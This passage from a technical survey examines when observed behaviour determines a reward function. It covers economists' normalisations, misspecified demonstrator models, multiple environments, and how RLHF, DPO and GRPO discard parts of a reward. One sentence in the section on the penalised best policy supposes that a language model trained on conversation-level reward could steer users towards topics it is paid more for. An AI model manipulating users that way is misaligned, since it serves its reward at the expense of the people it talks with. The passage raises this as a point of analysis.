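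Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is equivalent to the maximum-causal-entropy model. If the Gumbel distribution has mean 0 and scale 1, the expected value of the best option, including its hidden payoff, is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). This is also the soft value V(s) of an agent with an entropy bonus and λ = 1. The two models therefore have the same values and choice probabilities, so an observer can't tell from any record of states and actions whether the commuter likes variety or has good reasons for taking the bus that nobody else can see.

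The gap in identification is the same too. The choice probabilities reveal only differences in Q between actions in the same state:

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))/λ

Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models aren't identified without further restrictions. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out what remains unidentified in 2002, and Kang restates their result in IRL terms: two rewards produce the same choices exactly when they differ by a term of the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)]. This term is shaping with the sign of the potential reversed and an average over next states. Cao and colleagues later described the same family, writing v for Φ.

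### Choosing a zero point

Economists usually remedy this with a *normalisation*. They choose an "anchor" action in each state and set its reward to a known value, often 0. This supplies the one number per state that was missing.

Kang explains how to recover the rest of the reward, again with λ = 1:

1. For the anchor action, the reward is 0, so the general formula becomes V(s) = γE[V(S′)] − log π(anchor|s). This has only one solution, which gives V.
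2. The choice probabilities then give every action value, because Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a|s).
3. Subtracting γE[V(S′)] from Q(s, a) leaves the reward.

If the bus is the commuter's anchor, the first step gives V = 0.9V + 1.61, so V = 16.1 and the train's reward is 1.39. If the train is the anchor, V = 2.23 and the bus's reward is −1.39.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it "far from innocuous", because predictions may fail if the assumed reward is wrong. These claims are compatible. Every anchor fits the commuter's choices perfectly, so the data can never show that the economist picked the wrong one, but her anchor can still affect her predictions.

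Suppose the commuter's employer starts letting her work from home, and we know that a day at home is worth 0 to her. The table shows how often each version of her reward predicts she will stay at home.

| Version of her reward | Train | Bus | Predicted days at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 50% |
| Train as anchor | 0 | −1.39 | 44% |
| Bus as anchor | 1.39 | 0 | 17% |
| v = 20 | 1.78 | 0.39 | 12% |

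All four versions predict the same mix of trains and buses on the days she travels, but their predictions for the new option differ by a factor of four.

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test for such cases. A normalisation picks one member of each equivalence class, so data can determine the answer to a "what if" question only if the answer is the same for every member of the class. Otherwise, any precise answer comes from the normalisation. Gao is especially wary of percentages. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000% warmer in Celsius, but 53% warmer in Fahrenheit and 3.6% warmer in kelvins. Similarly, it makes no sense to say that a new timetable makes the commuter 10% better off if her starting value could be 0 or 20.

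Many useful questions pass the test. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. For example, always taking the train is worth 13.9 more than always taking the bus in all four versions. The observer can therefore compute such differences with the reward log π, without choosing an anchor. The observer can also use this reward to predict correctly what the agent would do if some of its options disappeared, such as when a bus route closes, but not to predict the effect of letting people work from home.

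The paper also generalises the anchor by letting an economist fix the average reward under any reference policy, rather than the reward of one action. A separate data set with recorded rewards might supply that average. The paper then constructs estimators with valid confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods generally lack.

Two other recent papers try to recover the discount factor, using assumptions that the choices themselves can't confirm. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) starts from Magnac and Thesmar's result that choice probabilities alone can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs, and gives conditions under which it can be identified. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers people who give extra weight to the present, and assumes that certain changes in their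 situation don't affect their immediate utility.

Better algorithms don't remove the gap. Adversarial IRL, for instance, trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and tries to learn the reward and the shaping potential separately. Kang shows that even if training succeeds perfectly in a deterministic environment, the classifier recovers only log π, which the observer could have found by counting the expert's actions in each state.

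### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its reward. Real people don't fit the standard models. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, strongly favouring the present, and are sensitive to risk.

Skalse and Abate call the observer's model robust to an error if, whatever the true reward is, the reward she infers is still in the correct equivalence class. If she needs the correct ranking of all policies, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust only to a wrong value of β.

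In the corridor, suppose the observer assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2. The log odds are 1.8 and 2, so she thinks staying loses twice as much reward as it does. But the ratio of the two losses is still 0.9, and this ratio determines the ranking of policies.

Now suppose that the agent is really a maximum-causal-entropy agent with λ = 1. Solving its equations shows that it chooses to stay 37% of the time in state 1 and 35% of the time in state 2. An observer who takes it for a Boltzmann-rational agent infers costs of 0.52 and 0.61, with a ratio of 0.85. The observer therefore wrongly concludes that waiting in state 2 for ever is worse than never leaving state 1, when the two are equally bad under the true reward.

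Reward inference with the maximum-causal-entropy model is robust only to a wrong value of λ, and inference that assumes the agent behaves optimally is not robust to any error in that assumption.

The earlier counts show that a noisy policy supplies one more number than the ranking of policies does, which helps explain why the noise level is the exception. A model that can account for every noisy policy, and changes smoothly with the reward, must depend on one number that doesn't affect the ranking. In both standard models, that number is the reward's scale, and an error in the noise level changes only the scale.

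If the observer needs only the correct optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model works even if the agent isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as the agent takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the optimal ones most often. A maximum-causal-entropy agent doesn't always meet this condition, because it can prefer an action with a lower return that leads to more choices. Suppose that one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and another leads to a state with 100 actions that all end it with a reward of 0. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the second action is worth 0.9 × log 100 ≈ 4.1 to the agent, which picks it 96% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise would conclude that the second action has the higher return.

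Errors about the environment or the discount factor are worse, because even the optimal policies may then be wrong. Suppose an agent can have 6 now or 10 one step later. If its discount factor is 0.5, the later reward is worth only 5, so it usually takes the 6. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.9 will attribute this choice to a low later reward instead of impatience. She might infer that the agent faces a loss of 8 now or a loss of 10 later. With a factor of 0.9, this fits the agent's choices exactly, because the advantage of acting now is −8 + 9 = 1, the same as 6 − 5. But with the agent's real discount factor of 0.5, the inferred reward favours waiting.

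Skalse and Abate prove that all the standard models have this weakness if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, provided that actions affect what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

Their test counts any departure from the correct class as a failure, even a small one. In the corridor, confusing the two kinds of noise would cause a learner trained on the inferred reward to lose at most about 5% of the range of possible returns, and going forward would still be the best policy. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves.

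## Do further environments or assumptions single out one reward?

If an agent's choices are noisy in a known way, an observer who watches it in one environment can determine its reward except for one number per state. Economists set those numbers by convention, but an observer can sometimes measure them by watching agents with the same reward in different circumstances.

Suppose one designer pays 10 for entering state 3 of the corridor, and another charges 10/9, or about 1.11, for every step. With γ = 0.9, a step spent staying put costs the agent 0.9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 under both rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 therefore behaves identically under the two. An agent with γ = 0.5 doesn't:

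| How often the agent stays in states 1 and 2 | Bonus of 10 | Fine of 1.11 per step |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 29%, 27% | 29%, 27% |
| γ = 0.5 | 8%, 1% | 43%, 36% |

Under the fine, the agent incurs the penalty for the current step whatever it does. Staying only adds a later fine, which an impatient agent discounts heavily.

With γ = 0.9, the two rewards differ by a shaping term with a potential of 11.1 in states 1 and 2. With γ = 0.5, no potential produces the same difference, because the change in the reward for staying in state 2 would require a potential of 2.2 there, while the change in the reward for leaving it would require 11.1.

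The observer has to know how noisy the agents are. The bonus and the fine rank all policies the same way at every discount factor, so the observer can identify the fine only from the size of the gaps in value between actions.

### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for maximum-causal-entropy agents and rewards of the form R(s, a). Suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, different transition probabilities, or both. A change to the reward leaves the first agent's behaviour as it was if it equals w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(S′)] for some function w of states. It leaves the second agent's behaviour as it was if it equals w̃(s) − γ₂E₂[w̃(S′)] for some function w̃. Watching both agents therefore can't reveal the change if

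w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(S′)] = w̃(s) − γ₂E₂[w̃(S′)]

for every state and action.

Some constant functions always satisfy this, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour in an endless task. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if there are no other solutions. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, if some reward is consistent with both.

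In the corridor, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the condition for staying is 0.1w(s) = 0.5w̃(s), so w̃ is a fifth of w. Substituting this into the condition for going forward from s to s′ gives 0.8w(s) = 0.8w(s′), so w is the same in all three states. Since the episode ends in state 3, w is 0 there and therefore everywhere, so the two agents determine the corridor's reward completely.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) provides a more practical test for larger environments. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The test places I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side for each action, then stacks the results into one matrix, which has 2n columns if there are n states. The policies determine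 the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. For 10 states and 4 actions, the matrix is 40 by 20 and needs a rank of 19.

The test is simpler if the environments differ only in their discount factors. Two discount factors are enough if only constant potentials Φ have an expected next value, E[Φ(S′)], that is the same for every action in each state.

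In practice, an observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin based on the second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to failing the test. With 4 actions, discount factors of at most 0.9 and errors of at most 0.01 in each transition matrix, a value above about 0.025 guarantees that the true matrix passes.

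### Where the test fails

The ring of 10 rooms fails this condition because every action takes the agent from an even room to an odd one or back. A potential of 1 in even rooms and −1 in odd rooms therefore has the same expected next value for both actions. A bonus for even rooms doesn't affect the agent's choices at any discount factor, so watching agents with other discount factors doesn't reveal it. Changing the dynamics can, for example by having clockwise moves sometimes leave the agent where it is, which makes the bonus affect its choices.

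Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the agent's choice shifts probability between the first two states but doesn't affect its chance of reaching the third. With two agents that have different discount factors, the matrix has a rank of 4 when it needs 5. The ranks they report for three discount factors imply that adding a third agent would be enough to meet the rank requirement.

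Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many agents and environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, one whose changes don't depend on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. The weather is exogenous for the commuter who chooses between the train and the bus. Her choices may show that she prefers the train when it rains, but not how much she dislikes rain itself, because subtracting 5 from the reward of every option on rainy days wouldn't change which option is best for her.

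### Recovering rewards in experiments

Cao and colleagues tested their theorem with random rewards and transition probabilities for 10 states and 5 actions. They ran six numerical searches, each from a random starting guess, for a reward that fitted one policy with γ = 0.95. The rewards they found reproduced the policy's action probabilities with errors of around 1 in 10,000, but didn't match the true reward. When they also fitted a policy with γ = 0.25, all six searches recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth the size of those with one policy, and Cao and colleagues attribute them to the optimiser.

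Rolland and colleagues also checked the rank in 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it was always 35, the number needed. They then used a 10 × 10 grid where the agent moves at random some of the time. Watching two agents was enough to recover the reward up to a constant, either when their grids had different amounts of randomness (0.4 and 0.2) or when they had different discount factors in the same grid.

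These experiments test the mathematics under favourable conditions. The agents were simulated and followed the assumed noise model exactly, and the experimenters knew the agents' policies.

### Choosing the environment

In *Towards resolving unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied the case where the observer can choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that with suitably chosen environments, the observer can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant, even if the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

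Choosing the environments helps an observer because she can offer the agent gambles like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose she already knows which of several rooms is best and which is worst, and sets their rewards to 1 and 0. To find the reward for another room, she builds an environment with two actions. One takes the agent to that room forever. The other takes it forever to the best room with probability p, and otherwise to the worst. An optimal agent gambles if p is greater than the room's reward. By setting p to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the observer can find the reward to within about 0.001 after 10 environments.

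Rolland and colleagues describe Amin and Singh's result as recovering the reward up to a constant, without mentioning scale. But an optimal agent's behaviour can't reveal the scale, so something else has to fix it, such as the choice of 0 and 1 above.

### Assuming more about the reward

An observer with only one environment can narrow the class by assuming that the reward has a particular form. The simplest assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. Cao and colleagues prove that one noisy policy then determines the reward up to a constant, under the same condition that makes two discount factors sufficient for R(s, a).

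In a deterministic environment, we can check this condition by linking any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. The policy fixes the reward if these links connect all the states. In the corridor, the agent can reach states 1 and 2 from state 1, and states 2 and 3 from state 2, so all the states are connected. The ring of 10 rooms fails because the links only join even rooms to even rooms and odd rooms to odd ones, but a ring of 9 rooms would pass.

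An assumption that singles out one reward can single out the wrong one. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives a reward of 10 for arriving, and an observer watching a Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.9 assumes that the reward for a step depends only on where the step starts. The only reward of that form that fits the agent's behaviour is a penalty of 1.11 per step in both states, so she would conclude that the designer penalises taking time. The agent's behaviour is equally consistent with the penalty and the arrival reward, and only her assumption favours the penalty.

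In larger environments, behaviour can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward has 10 unknown values that must satisfy 30 equations, so most noisy policies don't fit any such reward.

#### Fixed deadlines

A deadline helps identify the reward if the reward doesn't change over time. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider, so it chooses as if its discount factor were 0. With more steps left, the future counts for more. Watching one agent approach a deadline is therefore a little like watching several agents with different discount factors.

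A deadline distinguishes the bonus from the fine in the corridor. When the agent is in state 2 with one step left, going forward earns 10 under the bonus and staying earns nothing. Under the fine, both actions earn −1.11, so a noisy agent goes forward only half the time.

Kim and colleagues analysed deterministic environments with deadlines in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random transitions. They require that the agent can be in any state just before the last action, and that different sequences of actions divide its time between the states in sufficiently varied ways. In their three-state example, A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The agent can return to A in two or three steps, and a deadline of seven steps is long enough to fix the reward up to a constant. The ring of 10 rooms fails again because a return trip always takes an even number of steps.

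#### Rewards that change rarely or have few parts

Allowing the reward to change over time brings back the ambiguity. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 time steps, the reward has 400 numbers, and a noisy policy leaves 100 of them free, one for each state at each step.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards:

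1. Find the longest final stretch of time over which a single unchanging reward can explain the agent's behaviour.
2. When no unchanging reward can explain any more, mark a switch.
3. Start a new stretch from there and repeat until the beginning.

They prove that this always gives the fewest possible switches, and that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also look for rewards that combine as few features as possible, a harder problem that they recast as minimising the rank of a matrix and solve approximately.

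Shehab and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor and argue that rewards with fewer changes are easier to interpret. But several rewards can tie for the fewest changes, and the proof doesn't show that the one the algorithm chooses is the true one. If a designer really did change her reward often, the explanation would be misleadingly simple.

The assumption is safer when it comes from outside knowledge. Rolland and colleagues model a firm that decides how much to invest as its productivity, which it cannot influence, changes at random. In this setting, no number of observed firms can determine an arbitrary reward. But if we know that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, observing two firms is enough to recover all three weights exactly. Even the reward's additive constant is determined, because no weighted sum of these three quantities is constant.

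### Using a learned reward somewhere else

Skalse and Abate's warning about small errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor also applies to an observer who gets both right but then uses the inferred reward in another environment. Even if the transition probabilities differ in only one state, rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly can have different optimal policies in the new environment. Whatever the true reward is, some of the rewards that fit are as far apart in that environment as STARC distance allows. The same happens if only the discount factor changes, as long as actions affect what happens next.

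It seems strange that a tiny change in the environment could do so much damage. To see how, suppose the agent at the stream can either cross or wait, and waiting ends the episode with a reward of 3. The designer pays 10 for crossing successfully and 0 for failing. The learner has inferred −192 for success and 808 for failure instead. The table shows what crossing is worth under each reward:

| Probability of success | Designer's reward | Learned reward |
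|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.8 × (−192) + 0.2 × 808 = 8 |
| 0.81 | 8.1 | 0.81 × (−192) + 0.19 × 808 = −2 |

At 0.8, crossing is better than waiting by the same amount under both rewards. At 0.81, the agent should still cross, but a learner with the inferred reward waits. Since there are only two options, the rewards now rank all policies in opposite orders.

Every extra percentage point of success lowers the value of crossing by 10 under the learned reward, because that reward gives failure 1,000 more than success. If the probability changed by only 0.001, a gap of more than 5,000 between the two amounts would have the same effect. Successor-state redistribution puts no limit on the gap, so for any change in the probability, however small, we can find a reward that fails.

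Shaping does the same for discount factors. Suppose that one route to a goal passes through a halfway state and another avoids it, and give that state a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 900 to the reward for entering the state and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. After discounting, these changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If the same shaped reward is used with γ = 0.91, the halfway route loses 10, which could make the agent take the other route.

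These theorems guarantee that some of the rewards that fit are bad. They don't show that a learner would choose one. An algorithm biased toward small numbers would be unlikely to return −192 and 808, but that bias would be another assumption about the designer.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The positive theorems need two environments, while the negative ones allow only one. An observer who has watched the agent at success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.81 can rule out the learned reward above. If she knows that waiting pays 3, she has two equations for the rewards x and y for success and failure:

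0.8x + 0.2y = 8

0.81x + 0.19y = 8.1

The only solution is x = 10 and y = 0.

But because the two environments are so similar, she would need a lot of data. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 waits on about 67 of every 10,000 occasions in the first environment and 61 in the second. Chance alone typically changes each count by about 8. If chance swapped the two counts, she would infer a reward of about 6 for success and 16 for failure, and conclude that the designer preferred failure. If the success probability in the second environment were 0.2 instead, the agent would wait there most of the time and the difference would be obvious. Cao and colleagues make the same point more generally, that the equations have to be well conditioned so that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the reward.

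The results also differ in what the reward may depend on. Skalse and Abate allow R(s, a, s′), whereas the positive theorems assume R(s, a). This rules out redistribution, so Skalse and Abate's argument about transition probabilities doesn't apply. But if the designer's reward does depend on whether the crossing succeeds, assuming R(s, a) leads to other errors. At a success probability of 0.2, crossing is worth only 2 to her, less than waiting, but a learner that has inferred a fixed reward of 8 for crossing would still cross.

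An observer who watched agents at both 0.8 and 0.2 would find that no reward of the form R(s, a) fits both, because crossing would have to be 5 better than waiting for one agent and 1 worse for the other. This is the exception in Cao and colleagues' theorem.

Allowing the reward to depend on the outcome makes the observer's task much harder. The table uses the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, where R(s, a) has 40 numbers and R(s, a, s′) has 400. The counts are calculated from the definitions, assuming that every transition is possible, the transition probabilities have no special structure, and the observer knows each agent's noise level.

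| What the observer watches | Free dimensions of R(s, a) | Free dimensions of R(s, a, s′) |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 10 | 370 |
| One environment, two discount factors | 1 | 361 |
| Two environments | 1 | 340 |
| Any number of environments, one discount factor | 1 | at least 10 |
| Any number of environments, two discount factors | 1 | at least 1 |

Each environment supplies at most 30 new numbers, so reducing the 400 free dimensions of R(s, a, s′) to 10 takes at least 13 environments. The last 10 come from shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged for all transition probabilities, so the observer can't detect it by changing the dynamics alone and has to change the discount factor as well. For R(s, a), changing the dynamics is enough, but only because that form replaces Φ(s′) with its average, which depends on the transition probabilities.

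An observer who only wants to predict behaviour often doesn't need to identify a single reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two observed agents produces the right behaviour in a third environment if and only if watching an agent there would not narrow the class of possible rewards further. They tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with random wind. The wind is exogenous, so the reward always stays ambiguous. After they had watched four agents in different wind conditions, watching more added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward produced the right behaviour under new wind conditions.

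The investment model gave a similar result. Its matrix had 800 columns and a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed to determine the reward up to a constant. Even so, the rewards that fitted two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 also correctly predicted the behaviour of a firm with a standard deviation of 0.6. The third firm's environment was very different from the other two, but not in a way that distinguished between the remaining rewards.

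### When another player is part of the environment

In a two-player game, each player is part of the other's environment and can change it on purpose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a *leader* who commits to a policy and a *follower* who responds to it noisily. One of its examples is a wildlife ranger who has to anticipate what poachers will do.

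If the ranger always patrols in the same way, a poacher's choices depend on average rewards over the places where the ranger might be. This is the same problem as in the stream example, except that the ranger sets the probabilities. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader watches responses to only a single fixed policy, no method can guarantee her a loss below a certain level with probability greater than one half, however much data she collects.

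They therefore designed an algorithm that chooses the leader's policies so that she can learn about the follower's reward from the responses. After K rounds, the leader's loss from using the inferred reward is at most proportional to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes about four times as many rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in general. These guarantees apply to one-step games in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The leader doesn't need to recover the follower's reward exactly, as long as the inferred reward leads her to a policy that works well against the follower's response.

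## Which differences in reward disappear when language models are trained?

We can treat a language model answering a question as a one-step decision problem, in which the prompt x is the state, the answer y is the action, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each token leads to exactly one next state, so successor-state redistribution can't change any reward the model might receive.

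Potential-based shaping is also simpler here. If the prompt has potential Φ(x) and the end of the episode has potential 0, shaping adds f(x) = −Φ(x) to the reward for every answer. This amount can differ between prompts, but it's the same for all answers to one prompt.

### Comparing two answers to one prompt

The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the two usual stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use the results to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

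The Bradley–Terry model connects preferences to scores. It is the earlier formula for noisy comparisons, with scores in place of returns and a fixed noise level, so a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 give a preference of 73%, and so do rewards of 6 and 5. Adding f(x) to the reward for every answer therefore has no effect on the comparisons, so they can't tell us what f(x) is. With 100 prompts and 4 possible answers to each, comparisons determine 300 of the 400 rewards' dimensions and leave 100 free, one per prompt.

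We saw earlier that noisy comparisons of fragments can determine a reward completely, but those included comparisons between one step and an empty fragment. RLHF labellers don't compare an answer with no answer, or with an answer to a different prompt. Suppose a designer likes questions about gardening and dislikes questions about horoscopes. She might score two gardening answers at 10 and 9, and two horoscope answers at −10 and −11. Each pair differs by one point, so labellers who share her views would produce the same preferences for both pairs.

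Comparisons determine the scale of the reward, since with rewards of 2 and 0 people prefer the first answer 88% of the time, instead of 73% with rewards of 1 and 0. As with other noisy comparisons, the scale can be recovered only because people make mistakes. If everyone prefers the same answer, a larger gap in reward always fits the data better, so no finite gap fits best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used a public set of 170,000 dialogues, each ending with a pair of answers and a single preference label. To estimate the size of a gap from such data, a reward model has to pool similar pairs, so the estimate depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

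### The best policy when there is a penalty for change

In the second stage, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, π_ref, which is typically the model they started with. For each prompt, they maximise

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums are over answers. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to π_ref. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

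Rafailov and colleagues derive the best policy as follows:

1. Let Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and define a candidate policy π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) makes its probabilities sum to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Substitute this for r in the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)].
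4. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π to π*. Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when this divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*.

In short, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If we add f(x) to every reward, each term is multiplied by exp(f(x)/β), and so is Z(x), so the probabilities stay the same. If we double every reward, the effect is the same as halving β. With two answers, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1, the results are:

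| Reward for A and B | exp(r) for A and B | How often the best policy gives A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2.72 and 1 | 73% and 27% |
| 6 and 5 | 403 and 148 | 73% and 27% |
| 2 and 0 | 7.39 and 1 | 88% and 12% |

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged in an ordinary MDP, but here it changes the reward's weight relative to a penalty that isn't scaled with it.

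The trained model's answers also depend on the reference model. If the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B raise this to 23%, so the trained model still usually gives the worse answer. Someone who saw only its outputs might conclude that B has the higher reward. An observer who knows both models and β can avoid this mistake by using step 2 to recover the reward up to one unknown number per prompt, β log Z(x). A noisy agent's behaviour leaves the same ambiguity in the reward, with π in place of π/π_ref.

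All of this assumes that the model can't influence which prompts it gets. But in a longer conversation, an answer can affect what the user asks next. If the designer added 5 to the reward for every answer to a question about horoscopes, a model trained on the total reward for a conversation could earn more reward by steering users towards horoscopes.

### How direct preference optimisation picks one reward from each class

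Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the equation in step 2 and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula. Since β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ depends only on

β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

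DPO adjusts π to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by some f(x), and the trained model represents one reward from each class:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Every class has exactly one member for which Z(x) = 1, provided that the reference model gives every answer some positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this member. It is the only one because adding f(x) to it multiplies Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which equals 1 only if f(x) = 0.

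DPO is thus a form of canonicalisation. With an even split in the reference model and β = 1, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62, and so do rewards of 6 and 5. Rewards of 2 and 0 become 0.57 and −1.43. The designer's two gardening answers and her two horoscope answers would also get 0.38 and −0.62 under the same conditions. A negative number means only that training has made the answer less likely, not that she dislikes it.

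f(x) doesn't affect which policy is best, but it can affect how easily an algorithm finds that policy. Rafailov and colleagues argue that without the term β log Z(x), updates in standard reinforcement learning can vary so much that training becomes unstable. Developers often compensate by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, but the form of reward DPO uses makes this unnecessary.

The DPO experiments are consistent with this. In one, a sentiment classifier provided the true reward for completions of film reviews, and also labelled six pairs of completions for each of 25,000 openings. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when PPO had direct access to the true reward. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether DPO recovers the scale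 of a reward, because the classifier always labelled the more positive completion as better, without the kind of mistakes that Bradley–Terry assumes.

### Rewards normalised within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which discards more of the reward. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G answers and computes an advantage for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

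Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Rewards of (0, 0, 1, 1) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are (−1, −1, 1, 1). Rewards of (3, 3, 5, 5) have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives the same advantages.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes f(x), and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale. Because each group has its own standard deviation, the scale disappears separately for each prompt. Suppose a designer gives 100 for a correct drug dose, 1 for a correctly spelled greeting, and 0 for a mistake in either. If half the answers to each prompt are correct, GRPO gives both prompts the same advantages, despite the hundredfold difference in reward.

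Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that when a group has only two answers, the better one always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their rewards. Any change to the rewards that keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order therefore has no effect. Larger groups also preserve the relative sizes of the gaps. For example, the middle answer has an advantage of −0.59 in a group with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, but 0.59 in a group with rewards of 0, 9 and 10.

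Vojnovic and Yun also work out where GRPO training settles when it includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. We can apply their analysis to answers A and B, with A better and the reference model split evenly. Let p be the probability of A. In groups of two, A's expected advantage is 1 − p, because A is better than the other answer only when that answer is B. Training settles where this equals the pull of the penalty:

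1 − p = β(1 − 0.5/p)

With β = 1, the solution is p = 0.71, whether the rewards are 1 and 0, 6 and 5, or 2 and 0. With β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used software library, p is 0.98. Even a reward gap of 0.01 produces this 98/2 split, whereas the ordinary penalised optimum with the same β is 56/44. Someone who knew everything about this training procedure could therefore infer from the model's outputs that A had the higher reward, but not by how much.

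The designer also can't weaken the penalty by raising the rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, standard versions of GRPO include the penalty in the loss, so the normalisation doesn't rescale it along with the reward.

In practice, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of rewards only approximately. *OR Else* (2026) describes a small constant δ that prevents division by a standard deviation close to zero. With δ = 0.0001 added to the standard deviation, rewards of (0, 0, 0.001, 0.001) give advantages of about ±0.83 instead of ±1.

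Normalisation can also make a theoretically harmless difference in reward affect training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents that receive a shaping reward at each step of a task. The shaping terms cancel in the total return, but they don't cancel within individual steps, and the version of GRPO in the experiments normalised the rewards of individual steps. The shaping terms could therefore dominate the advantages even though they barely changed the return. Training collapsed with these rewards, but not in baseline runs with the same normalisation.

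### What changes without the division

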